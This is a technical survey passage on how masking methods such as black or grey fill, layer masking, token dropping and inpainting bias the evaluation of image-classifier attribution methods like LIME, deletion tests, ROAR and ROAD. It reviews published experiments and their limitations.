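The article tries several other references, and each has its own problem. A blurred copy of the photograph gives low scores to smooth areas, because blurring hardly changes them. An image whose colours are as far as possible from the photograph's avoids the zeros, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it represents absence poorly. Averaging the scores over many references from the training data keeps the method from overlooking any one colour, but takes more computation. The article does not name a best choice.

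### Testing explanations by deletion

A deletion test is a common way to choose between explanations that disagree. The investigator removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks how quickly the prediction changes. Removing the features that a model relies on should change its prediction sooner than removing others.

Jain and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-50 and ViT-S, using three LIME explanations and a random one for each network. The first LIME explanation came from the network itself, the second from a network with the same architecture but a different random initialization, and the third from the other architecture, so the ResNet was tested with the ViT's explanations and vice versa.

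On ViT-S, the results were as expected. Removing the patches in the network's own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by removing those in its twin's explanation. Removing the patches in the ResNet's explanation or the random one had little effect.

On ResNet-50, blacking out patches changed predictions at about the same rate under all four explanations. Removing random patches had as much effect as removing those LIME had identified as most important. The results were similar with superpixels instead of square patches, and even random removal quickly changed the ResNet's predictions. Random removal also affected ViT-S more than it had with square patches, probably because the superpixels were larger on average.

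The equal scores don't prove that the ResNet's explanations are as bad as random ones. If a few black squares anywhere in the image are enough to change the prediction, even a perfect explanation would score like a random one. Jain and colleagues conclude that the bias in the test outweighs the importance of the removed patches. The colour experiment gives separate evidence against the explanations themselves, so for a standard ResNet, missingness bias damages both the explanations and the test used to evaluate them.

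The test gave the ViT's explanations an advantage because it dropped tokens, the same operation LIME had used to estimate each patch's importance. The ResNet had a similar advantage, since both its explanations and its test painted over patches, but its explanations still scored no better than random ones.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on the networks they had trained with half the patches missing. The retrained ResNet's own explanation now beat the other three, while the results for ViT-S barely changed. The network design and the LIME procedure were the same as before, so the ResNet's earlier failure was not inherent to convolutional networks or to LIME. Other remedies don't require retraining the network. Balasubramanian and Feizi carry the mask through its layers, and Sridhar and colleagues correct its outputs before LIME uses them.

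### Masks found by optimisation

LIME hides patches at random. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed a different approach in 2017, which is to search for the smallest mask that destroys the prediction and to treat that mask as the explanation. Jain and colleagues built a version with one number m per patch, between 0 (fully hidden) and 1 (fully visible). It blends the photograph with a black image in those proportions, adds a little noise, and adjusts the 196 numbers to minimise

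0.01 × (total amount hidden) + 0.2 × (roughness of the mask) + (score of the class)

The first term keeps the mask small, the second discourages scattered holes, and the third rewards masks that lower the score of the predicted class.

This method could be used only on ResNet-50, because it adjusts each mask value m in small steps and a token is either present or absent. In the deletion test, the learned masks did no better than LIME or a random selection.

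An optimised mask is arguably more exposed to missingness bias than LIME is. The search favours any small mask that lowers the score, whether it covers the dog or forms a black shape that the network classifies as something else. The roughness penalty discourages crossword patterns, but not a single misleading shape. Fong and Vedaldi preferred to delete pixels by blurring them, so this result counts more against the version that blacks them out than against the original method. Since the deletion test on a standard ResNet doesn't separate good explanations from bad ones, it can't show how bad the learned masks were.

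### Retraining the model before testing

Four years earlier, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) had raised the same doubt about deletion tests in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Accuracy may fall after pixels are removed because the pixels carried information or because the model has never seen such images, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes. Their solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), applies the same removal to the training images, trains a new model on them so that images with gaps are no longer out-of-distribution, and measures that model's accuracy.

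ROAR first computes an attribution for every training and test image. It then replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each image with the dataset's average colour, trains a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images and tests it on the altered test set. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues did this for 18 methods on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They made 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

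A normal ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. When 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so lost information can't account for the original network's drop to 0.5%.

Retraining also changed how well popular attribution methods scored. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) and integrated gradients seemed to work when the model was not retrained, because removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy quickly. After retraining, all three did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector, which does not use the model at all. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting attributions, clearly beat the random ranking.

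### Does a retrained model explain the original?

The main objection to ROAR, as to any method that retrains the model, is that the new model may rely on different features. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features. An attribution method that gives all the credit to that feature is correct. But if ROAR removes the feature, the retrained model will use the other one and be nearly as accurate, so ROAR will give the correct attribution a bad score.

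Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that redundant features are a problem. They argue that if the retrained model loses accuracy, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. To detect redundancy, they measure accuracy at several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop once all the copies of some information are gone.

Hooker and colleagues also used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which contain information about the label. All 16 contain varying amounts of the same noise, which is much larger than the signal. They fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were a good one, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

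They take this as a success for ROAR. But a linear model fitted to such data also gives weight to the uninformative features, because it can use them to subtract the shared disturbance from the informative ones. When a constant replaces an uninformative feature, part of the disturbance stays in the sum and accuracy falls. The original model did use these features, although another model can do without them. Whether it is a mistake to rank them highly depends on whether the attribution is supposed to describe the model or the data. ROAR measures the data, which seriously limits its use for finding out why a particular model made a particular decision.

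The other drawback is the computation required. ROAR needs a new model for every attribution method at every level of removal, so *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) restricted its ROAR experiment to the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. There, removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest did not reduce accuracy until 70% were gone. More importantly, methods with smooth attribution maps scored slightly better, and smoothing the map of the paper's own method brought its score up to theirs.

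In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that applying a Gaussian blur to an attribution map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three datasets and nine kinds of map. Blurring also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant that fills in the removed pixels instead of retraining. The blur is computed from the map alone, so it can't add information about the model and should not help in a test of how well the map describes the model.

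The likely reason is that blurred maps remove compact areas. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs, neither of which uses the model. The retrained network was 70.99% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28.15% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can largely reconstruct scattered missing pixels but not a large missing block.

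This complicates the good results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Part of their lead over a random ranking may come from removing compact areas, so scattered random pixels are a weak baseline for them. A fairer control would remove random areas of similar size and shape. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how smooth the maps are alongside the ROAR scores, but they don't advise against using ROAR.

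### Deletion tests from 2024 onwards

Several newer tests try to limit the effect of unfamiliar inputs without training a new model for every attribution method. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model once, on images with random parts missing, and uses the fine-tuned model to test every method. Because the missing parts aren't chosen using any attribution, they can't favour one. The test also never removes a larger share of the input than the fine-tuning did. For example, if the limit is 10%, or about 19 of 196 patches, and an explanation consists of 98 patches, the test removes 19 of those 98 at random and repeats this with other random selections.

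To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct order they knew, so they took a good attribution method and made worse and worse versions of it by adding random error. The ordinary deletion test sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer, which agrees with what Jain and colleagues saw on ResNet-50. F-Fidelity recovered the correct order more reliably than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. The check depends on the starting method being good, because adding errors to a poor explanation may not make it worse. The fine-tuned model is also still a substitute for the original, though a closer one than a network trained from scratch.

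Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, kept the original model and studied the fill instead. They used the deletion test to rank more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a range of fill values. The ranking changed greatly with the fill value, and similarly so on a vision transformer.

Even for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, which attribution method scores best provably depends on how the test alters the features. If the test replaces a feature with zero, the output changes by the weight times the feature's value, so the best ranking orders features by that product. If the test adds random noise to the feature instead, the change depends only on the weight and the noise, so the best ranking orders features by weight. Take two features with weights 3 and 1 and values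 0.1 and 0.9. Their products are 0.3 and 0.9, so the zero test favors methods that rank the second feature first, while the noise test favors methods that rank the first feature first.

Sturmfels and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested integrated gradients on 1,000 photographs. The version with a blurred reference did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a study of language models, makes a similar observation about Value Zeroing, which sets a feature to zero and records the change in the prediction. In theory, no method should beat Value Zeroing in a deletion test that measures the same change.

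Picard and colleagues measured the two causes, lost information and unfamiliarity, separately for each fill. They measured lost information by how far the logits shrank as the fill spread over the image, and unfamiliarity by how far the altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. The common fills involved a trade-off because those that removed more information also produced less familiar images. For most fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the fill covered the whole image.

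They ran the same analysis on the insertion test, which starts from an image made only of the fill and adds the top-ranked pixels back. Its rankings changed much less between fills, but 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out-of-distribution, so a method scores well mostly by bringing the image back to something familiar. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from early steps, when the images were still fairly normal.

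Their remedy is to make a separate fill for each model. They optimise an image until the features entering the network's last layer are all close to zero, so that it contains almost nothing the model can use. This fill balanced the two measures better than the common fills did, but that doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is right.

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) argues that a low score on any deletion test may come from masking artefacts or from interactions between features, and that only independent knowledge of the right answer can establish that the test is wrong. Synthetic data can provide that knowledge. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable parts, to check whether attributions predict the effects of two kinds of removal held back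 for the test, inpainting and texture replacement. An attribution that only reflects the model's response to blacked-out regions should fail this check.

Some papers take simpler precautions. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chose the average colour as its fill before looking at the test images, then repeated the evaluation with a blur. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) compares each deletion with a random deletion of the same number of elements. That comparison alone would have revealed the problem on Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50.

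These checks matter more now that some researchers train explanations on the deletion score. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce attributions with good deletion and insertion scores. If part of the score comes from the fill, this training will reward maps that score well because of how the model responds to the fill, and a test with the same fill will not detect the problem.

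## Mask outlines that reveal the hidden object

A mask cut exactly to the outline of a pair of sunglasses hides the sunglasses but leaves a sunglasses-shaped patch in the photograph. Balasubramanian and Feizi use this example to show how a mask's shape can affect a prediction. If the classifier still predicts "sunglasses", an investigator would conclude that it relies on the surrounding face, although it may be responding to the patch. This error is harder to spot than a mistaken prediction of "crossword puzzle", because the predicted label is still correct.

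A looser mask, such as a rectangle, would hide the outline, but it would also cover the nose and ears, and the investigator may want to know how much those matter. A rectangle can also resemble an object, such as a crate, and it still shows roughly how large the hidden object is. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) estimated how much this size helps a network classify the object, using nine broad ImageNet classes such as "dog" and "insect". They trained one network on objects cut out and pasted onto black, then tested it on photographs in which they had overwritten the box around the object. It classified about 23% correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds scored about 15%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the accuracy above chance to the size of the box, so a rectangle seems to reveal a little information about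 the class.

### Cutting the mask into four pieces

The background alone may be enough for a model to classify a masked photograph correctly, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the outline matters. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of similar pictures correctly. All 35 classifiers in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) also beat chance on pictures that showed only the background. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore needed a control that separates the effect of the outline from that of the background.

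They used Pixel ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs in which annotators have marked the pixels of each object, and kept the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They masked each photograph in two ways. The object mask covers exactly the object. To make the broken mask, they cut the 224-by-224 object mask into four pieces of 112 by 112 pixels and moved each piece to the opposite corner. If the object is small and central, the broken mask consists of four fragments in the outer corners and leaves the object visible. The broken mask covers as many pixels as the object mask, but its shape no longer reveals the class.

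Accuracy on these photographs starts at 100%, so the reasoning behind the control comes down to two lines:

accuracy with the object mask = 1 − c(object) − b + s

accuracy with the broken mask = 1 − c(broken) − b

Here c is the accuracy lost from the content each mask hides, b is the accuracy lost from the fill, and s is the accuracy gained from the outline. The gap between the two accuracies is c(object) − c(broken) − s. The b terms cancel because both masks cover the same area, and the content terms are the same for every fill. So if black gives a smaller gap than another fill, the outline must help the network more when the mask is black.

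Black and grey masks each gave a smaller average gap than layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi designed to keep the network from processing the mask.

The argument depends on a fill lowering accuracy by the same number of percentage points under both masks, which may not be true. Suppose that outlines have no effect and that black fill makes the network lose a quarter of its correct answers. If a harmless fill gives 80% accuracy with the broken mask and 20% with the object mask, black gives 60% and 15%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 45, as though the outline had helped. But black would then also score below layer masking when the object is hidden. Balasubramanian and Feizi instead found that layer masking had the lowest average accuracy of the three methods with the object mask, so a black or grey patch in the shape of the object probably did help the network.

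### Sunglasses, obelisks and black grouse

The outline helped most for classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks. Colour probably contributed too, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks often grey. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses looks much like a picture of sunglasses. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on attributions for vision transformers, gives an extreme example in which painting black over a black drawing on a white page leaves the drawing almost unchanged.

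For T-shirts, the gap was even negative with some fills, meaning the network recognised the T-shirt more often when the mask covered it than when the broken mask left parts of it visible. An investigator who relied on the object mask would greatly overestimate how much the network uses the surroundings.

For other classes, the mask's outline caused errors. With a black mask, ResNet-50 often classified the prairie grouse, a brown bird, as a black grouse, and the colourful bee eater as a kite or a vulture. A bird-shaped black patch looks like a black bird, so the network predicts another class even though the rest of the picture may support the correct one. An investigator would then underestimate how much the network uses the surroundings. This partly cancels the overestimate for classes where the outline helps, so an average over classes understates how much a mask's shape can distort the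 result for any one class.

### How layer masking works

Layer masking passes the mask through the network along with the image, so each layer can exclude the hidden region. It works without retraining but requires access to the network's internal layers.

Before each convolution, the method sets the hidden cells to zero and then fills a narrow strip just inside the mask, a step called neighbour padding. Each hidden cell that touches visible cells takes their average, so a cell with three visible neighbours of 90, 100 and 110 becomes 100. The filled cells then count as visible, and the next round fills the cells behind them. The method runs k rounds for a filter k cells wide. A filter at the edge of the mask then covers a gradual continuation of the picture instead of a sudden drop to zero.

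The filter then runs over the padded picture. Results from deep inside the mask contain nothing useful, so the method discards them. It keeps results from the edge, which combine real and filled cells, because discarding them would shrink the visible area at every layer until nothing was left. The method updates the mask by max pooling, which takes the largest mask value under the filter, where 1 means visible and 0 means hidden. An output cell therefore counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible cell. The next layer sets the remaining cells to zero again and repeats the padding. Where ResNet-50 adds the outputs of two branches, the method keeps only the cells that are visible in both.

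Near the end, ResNet-50 averages each feature over a grid of 49 positions. Zeros at the hidden positions would lower the averages, so layer masking divides each average by the visible share of the grid. If a feature adds up to 60 over 30 visible positions, the ordinary average is 60/49, or about 1.2, and the rescaled average is 60/30, or 2.

The pixels under the mask cannot affect the output, because the method sets them to zero before the network processes the image. The mask's outline can still affect it, because it determines which cells the method pads and which positions enter the final average. The method is meant to keep this effect small, but experiments are needed to check whether it does.

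### What layer masking changed

Balasubramanian and Feizi hid a growing share of each photograph's 16-pixel patches, plotted accuracy and class entropy against that share, and computed the area under each curve. A larger area is better.

| ResNet-50, area under the curve | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random patches first | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Accuracy, most salient patches first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
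| Class entropy, random patches first | 2.574 | 3.289 | 5.651 |
| Class entropy, most salient patches first | 4.570 | 4.807 | 5.782 |

With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy after losing half its patches at random. DeiT transformers were still more robust.

The order in which patches are removed gives separate evidence that shape matters. The most salient patches mostly lie on the object, so hiding them first should harm predictions more than hiding random patches. With black and grey fills, it harmed them less. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the pattern of the hidden patches, because salient patches form a connected area while random ones look like a maze. With layer masking, hiding salient patches reduced accuracy more than hiding random ones, as expected.

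Most of the improvement comes from the neighbour padding. Averaged over several kinds of segment and all three orders of removal, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.440 for grey and 0.560 for layer masking. Padding with zeros instead lowered the layer masking score to 0.450, hardly better than grey. Partial convolution, an older technique for filling holes in pictures, scales up the results at the edge of a hole to make up for the missing cells. On random patches it reached only 0.192, close to the 0.181 for black. This supports the paper's earlier suggestion that the abrupt edge causes much of the trouble.

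The gain varied between networks. On DenseNet, another convolutional design, layer masking scored nearly twice as high as grey for random square patches (0.477 against 0.256). For random irregular segments that followed the picture's contours, the two tied at 0.456.

### LIME with layer masking

Layer masking also improved LIME explanations for ResNet-50. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared the scores of 16-pixel patches with the annotated outline of the object in 512 photographs. Their alignment score is 1 if the patch scores match the object perfectly and about 0 if they are random. Black fill scored 0.020, grey fill 0.078 and layer masking 0.250. The low score for black fits the finding that a black fill makes LIME explanations of this network nearly useless. But alignment is a valid measure of an explanation only if the network relies on the object, and an investigator would use LIME to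 find out whether it does.

A deletion test avoids that assumption. After Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the 20 top-ranked patches, accuracy was 0.701 for explanations made with black fill, 0.609 with grey fill and 0.334 with layer masking, where lower is better. The test filled the removed patches with grey, which should have favoured the explanations made with grey, so layer masking's better score is more convincing than it would be in a neutral test. However, part of the fall in accuracy probably comes from the fill, as in other deletion tests on a standard ResNet.

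On EfficientNet and MobileNet, whose training included grey patches, grey did better than layer masking in the deletion test (0.646 against 0.688 for EfficientNet and 0.526 against 0.656 for MobileNet). Layer masking still had the better alignment score on both. Grey's lead in the deletion test may therefore come only from the shared fill.

Layer masking also suits LIME's formula, which assumes that the patches' contributions add up. To test this, Balasubramanian and Feizi ran ResNet-50 on each patch alone, added up the resulting features, and compared the sum with the features of the whole photograph. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, was 0.385 with black, 0.437 with grey and 0.649 with layer masking. For a vision transformer it was about 0.09 with black, grey or token dropping, so LIME's formula fits a transformer badly even when the missing patches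 are removed rather than filled with a colour.

### Training on grey masks does not remove the outline

Some training recipes paint grey patches over the training images, and a ResNet-50 trained this way handles grey masking well. When random patches were hidden, the area under its accuracy curve was 0.723 for grey, 0.651 for black and 0.605 for layer masking. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.240 with grey.

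Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the broken-mask experiment on this network. Average accuracy with black or grey was now comparable to or better than with layer masking. But for sunglasses and megaliths, the gap between the object mask and the broken mask was still smaller with black and grey than with layer masking, which suggests the network still used the outline.

This is probably because such training places grey patches without regard to what the picture shows. The patches' outlines carry no information about the class, so the network learns to ignore grey but not a grey patch shaped like sunglasses. To learn to ignore the shape too, it would need training images in which sunglasses-shaped patches covered parts of dogs and teapots.

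Grey fill can work better than layer masking for some classes. The mask of a pizza or a crate covers most of the photograph, and its outline reveals little about the class. When the broken mask left parts of such objects visible, this network did best with grey, the fill used in its training. Balasubramanian and Feizi recommend choosing the masking method to suit the image and the purpose.

### Masks that carry most of the class information

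If the training masks followed the objects, the outline would help predict the label in every training image, and the network would learn to use it. ROAR, which tests a ranking of pixels by removing the top-ranked ones and retraining the network, comes close to training on such masks. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out the consequences in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

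A simple example has two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good attribution ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR replaces them with grey and retrains the network. The network then only has to learn which side the grey is on. Its accuracy stays near 100%, so ROAR gives the good attribution a very poor score.

Their general account uses mutual information. I(C; M) is the number of bits by which knowing the mask M reduces uncertainty about the class C. A vertical bar means "given", so I(C; M | x′) is what the mask adds for someone who already has the filled image x′. The image and the mask together carry a fixed amount of information about the class, and it makes no difference which of them one counts first:

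I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M)

Moving one term across gives

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. ROAR should measure only I(C; x′ | M), the information in the visible pixels once the mask is known, but it also measures I(C; M), the information in the mask itself. The subtracted term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, offsets I(C; M) when the mask is hard to locate in the filled image. If every removed pixel has the same reserved colour, anyone can locate the mask, so the mitigator is zero and the mask's information counts in full. In the left-and-right example, the visible pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1 bit, which is enough to separate two equally common classes perfectly.

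To test how much masks reveal about an image, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone. The masks came from eight attribution methods applied to CIFAR-10. With the most informative masks, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. Attribution maps often trace an object's contours, so a mask made from one can show the object's rough shape.

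A small network trained to pick out the pixels replaced by the dataset's average colour made almost no errors, so the mitigator must be close to zero.

In the sunglasses example, an ordinary ResNet-50 has learned from photographs what sunglasses look like, and a dark silhouette is similar enough to trigger that class. In ROAR, the network is retrained on thousands of masked examples with their labels, so it can also learn to associate a class with mask patterns that look nothing like the object, such as "grey on the left".

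### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues try to stop the leak by making the mask hard to find. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of the eight pixels around it. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours average 120 and the diagonal ones 90, the pixel becomes 110. Where removed pixels are next to each other, their values depend on one another, so the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to detect pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

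ROAD resembles neighbour padding, since both continue the picture smoothly into the masked area. ROAD does this once, on the input, and then runs the network as usual.

With a good attribution, accuracy should fall quickly in a test that removes the most relevant pixels first and slowly in one that removes the least relevant first. When the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients ranked last of the four methods in its family in one test and first in the other. With ROAD's fill, it ranked first in both. The table gives the rank correlations for all eight methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

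| Rankings compared, on CIFAR-10 | Average colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the rankings any more. Testing one attribution method then took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes on the same hardware.

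Two tests can agree because they share a bias, so consistency doesn't prove correctness. The improvement also didn't fully carry over to the larger photographs of Food-101. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed closely, but without retraining, which is how ROAD is meant to run, the two orders of removal agreed slightly less with the new fill than with the average colour.

ROAD's fill makes the mask harder to find but doesn't hide it completely. Interpolating across a large hole produces a smooth area whose extent is still easy to see, which may partly explain why blurred attribution maps score better than they should on both ROAD and ROAR. Rong and colleagues found that a generative network hid the mask better, but it took a lot of computation to train and added patterns to a dog that weren't in the original photograph.

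### The gap that token dropping leaves

Dropping tokens makes a transformer insensitive to baseline colour, because no fill enters the network. Balasubramanian and Feizi write that it would make the model "completely insensitive to choice of baseline color and the shape of the mask", but insensitivity to shape doesn't follow. The remaining tokens keep their positional encodings, so the missing positions can be inferred from those that are present. *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a paper on privacy and positional encodings, confirms that a patch's location is easy to recover from its encoding. In Rong and colleagues' terms, the mitigator is zero, as it is for a reserved colour.

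This information enters the computation in the first attention layer. Suppose a token gives equal weight to all visible patches, and ignore the scaling that the network applies beforehand. Write p(j) for the positional encoding of patch j and P for the average encoding of all 196 patches. If n patches are missing, the attention output includes the average encoding of the visible ones, which is

(196P − sum of p(j) over the missing patches) / (196 − n)

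P is the same for every photograph, so this average depends only on which patches are missing. Two gaps of the same size but different shape will generally give different values.

When choosing a class, a standard transformer probably gets much less help from a gap than a ResNet gets from a black silhouette. Ordinary training always supplies all 196 patches, so the average never varies and the network can't learn to associate a gap's shape with a class. The gap also has no colour that could make it look like dark sunglasses, and its outline is coarse because it follows the grid of patches.

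The retraining experiment by Jain and colleagues doesn't settle whether dropping tokens stops a model from learning the class from the shape of the mask, because they dropped tokens at random and random gaps carry no information about the class. If a transformer were retrained on gaps chosen by an attribution method, as in ROAR, it could learn to predict the class from the missing positions, and dropping the tokens would not prevent this.

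Removing the positional encodings as well would scramble the photograph and might not hide the gap. *DropPos* (2023) describes training vision transformers to predict where patches belong after some of their positional encodings have been withheld. This training relies on the patches' content containing clues to their positions, and the same clues could show where patches are missing.

The broken-mask experiment would be a good test of this, but Balasubramanian and Feizi ran it only on convolutional networks. *SpurLens* comes closest to testing object-shaped gaps in transformers. It dropped the tokens that covered an annotated object and asked three multimodal models whether the object was in the picture. They still answered "yes" for 15% to 50% of the images, depending on the model, the dataset and how typical the surroundings were. They answered "yes" for at most 7% of entirely black images,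 so a general tendency to say "yes" explains little of the result.

The paper attributes the high rates to unfamiliar inputs and to reliance on the surroundings. The surroundings do matter, since every model answered "yes" more often when objects that usually appear with the missing one were in view. The shape of the gap could also have contributed, because the dropped tokens followed the object's outline. One way to test this would be to enlarge each gap to a rectangle and compare it with an irregular gap of the same size that also covers the whole object. Scattering the same number of dropped tokens wouldn't work as a control, because it would expose parts of the object.

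## Hidden regions filled with realistic content

An investigator can avoid both a coloured patch and a visible outline by repainting the hidden region with plausible content. A generative model, which learns from many photographs how to produce new ones, proposes the content, and the investigator runs the classifier on the repainted pictures. Averaging the resulting predictions gives an estimate of the ideal output A, the average prediction over everything that could lie behind the mask.

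### Keeping the fewest pixels

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, filled hidden regions with inpainters, networks that fill a hole in a picture from its surroundings. Their method, FIDO, looks for the smallest part of a photograph that keeps the predicted class's score high when an inpainter fills in the rest. Every pixel starts with a 50% chance of staying visible. FIDO draws a batch of random masks, fills the hidden pixels, runs the classifier, and adjusts the chances so that the score rises and fewer pixels stay visible. It repeats these steps for about a minute on one graphics processor, and the final chances serve as the attribution.

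The method can also search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, as Fong and Vedaldi did. That version produced more artefacts, especially with an average-colour fill. Chang and colleagues suspect the task is too easy, because ImageNet has 999 other classes and many small changes will raise the score of one of them.

One study compared six ways to fill hidden pixels, using the average colour, blur, random colours, a local average of the visible pixels, and two inpainters, which generate realistic content. When random pixels were hidden in 1,000 photographs, a ResNet gave the correct class a higher probability with the inpainters than with the other fills. Hiding random pixels seldom removes what identifies an object, so much of the difference probably comes from the fills.

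The attributions themselves had mixed results. One measure crops the photograph to a box around the highlighted pixels and gives lower, better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognises. FIDO with the stronger inpainter scored −0.021, compared with 0.836 for the average colour and 0.392 for boxes drawn by people. But when Chang and colleagues used the highlighted pixels to locate the object, this version failed on 57.0% of images, the most of any fill, compared with 46.9% for drawing the same central box on every image. They argue that the attribution marks only the few pixels the classifier needs, which don't fill the large boxes that people draw.

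*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes another problem. FIDO keeps part of the object and uses an inpainter to fill in the background, which the inpainter was not trained to do. On photographs of birds, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. If the classifier still predicts "goose" for such a picture, the few original pixels may not have been enough on their own to produce that prediction.

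### Inpainting inside LIME

Agarwal and Nguyen therefore had the inpainter replace objects with background. They added the inpainter to three existing methods: a square patch that slides across the picture, LIME, and a modified version of Fong and Vedaldi's optimised mask.

One example shows how much the fill can matter. A ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391. Greying out parts of the background instead, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. From these results, an investigator would conclude that the background matters more than the car. With inpainted fills, the probability dropped much less in both cases.

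Inpainting also nearly eliminated the class skew. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 masked copies of each. With grey fill, the network assigned about 20.5% of the copies to just three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). With inpainting, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

LIME's explanations also became more consistent. Agarwal and Nguyen divided each photograph into 150 superpixels and ran LIME five times with fresh random masks. The average rank correlation between the resulting maps was 0.155 with grey fill and 0.379 with inpainting, which is still low. The increase fits the earlier argument that responses to the whole pattern of patches act as noise in LIME's formula.

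With inpainting, LIME's score in a deletion test improved from 0.136 to 0.117 (lower is better), while random maps scored 0.208. The test replaced deleted pixels with zeros instead of inpainting them, so the inpainted explanations had no built-in advantage. But the model was a standard ResNet, and the zeros themselves can change its predictions.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether inpainting removes an object by covering the birds in 1,000 photographs, following each bird's outline. A second classifier, Inception-v3, still named the correct species in 26.4% of the photographs with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Agarwal and Nguyen take the low figure for inpainting as a sign that it removes the bird effectively. The even lower figure for noise makes this hard to judge, because a fill can also lower accuracy by disrupting the prediction.

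### When the generator puts the object back

The main objection to inpainting is that the generator may restore what the investigator wanted to remove. Suppose the mask covers a dog's snout but leaves its eyes, ears and fur visible. The most plausible fill is another snout. If the probability of "dog" then falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the snout gets a score of 0.01, even though the network may rely on it heavily. A better generator won't solve this, because it will paint a more realistic snout.

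Agarwal and Nguyen's weaker results fit this objection. On birds and medium-sized objects, LIME was less consistent when they inpainted the hidden regions than when they filled them with grey, because the probability of the original class stayed high whichever regions they hid. The inpainter may have completed the object, or enough of it may have remained visible.

A generator can restore a hidden object from small traces left around the mask. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the inpainter LaMa repainted hidden rose hips from remnants of the fruit at the mask's edge. Widening the mask by a few pixels made LaMa paint background instead, and the classifier's confidence fell significantly. The wider mask also hides some of the surroundings, so part of that fall may come from losing other content.

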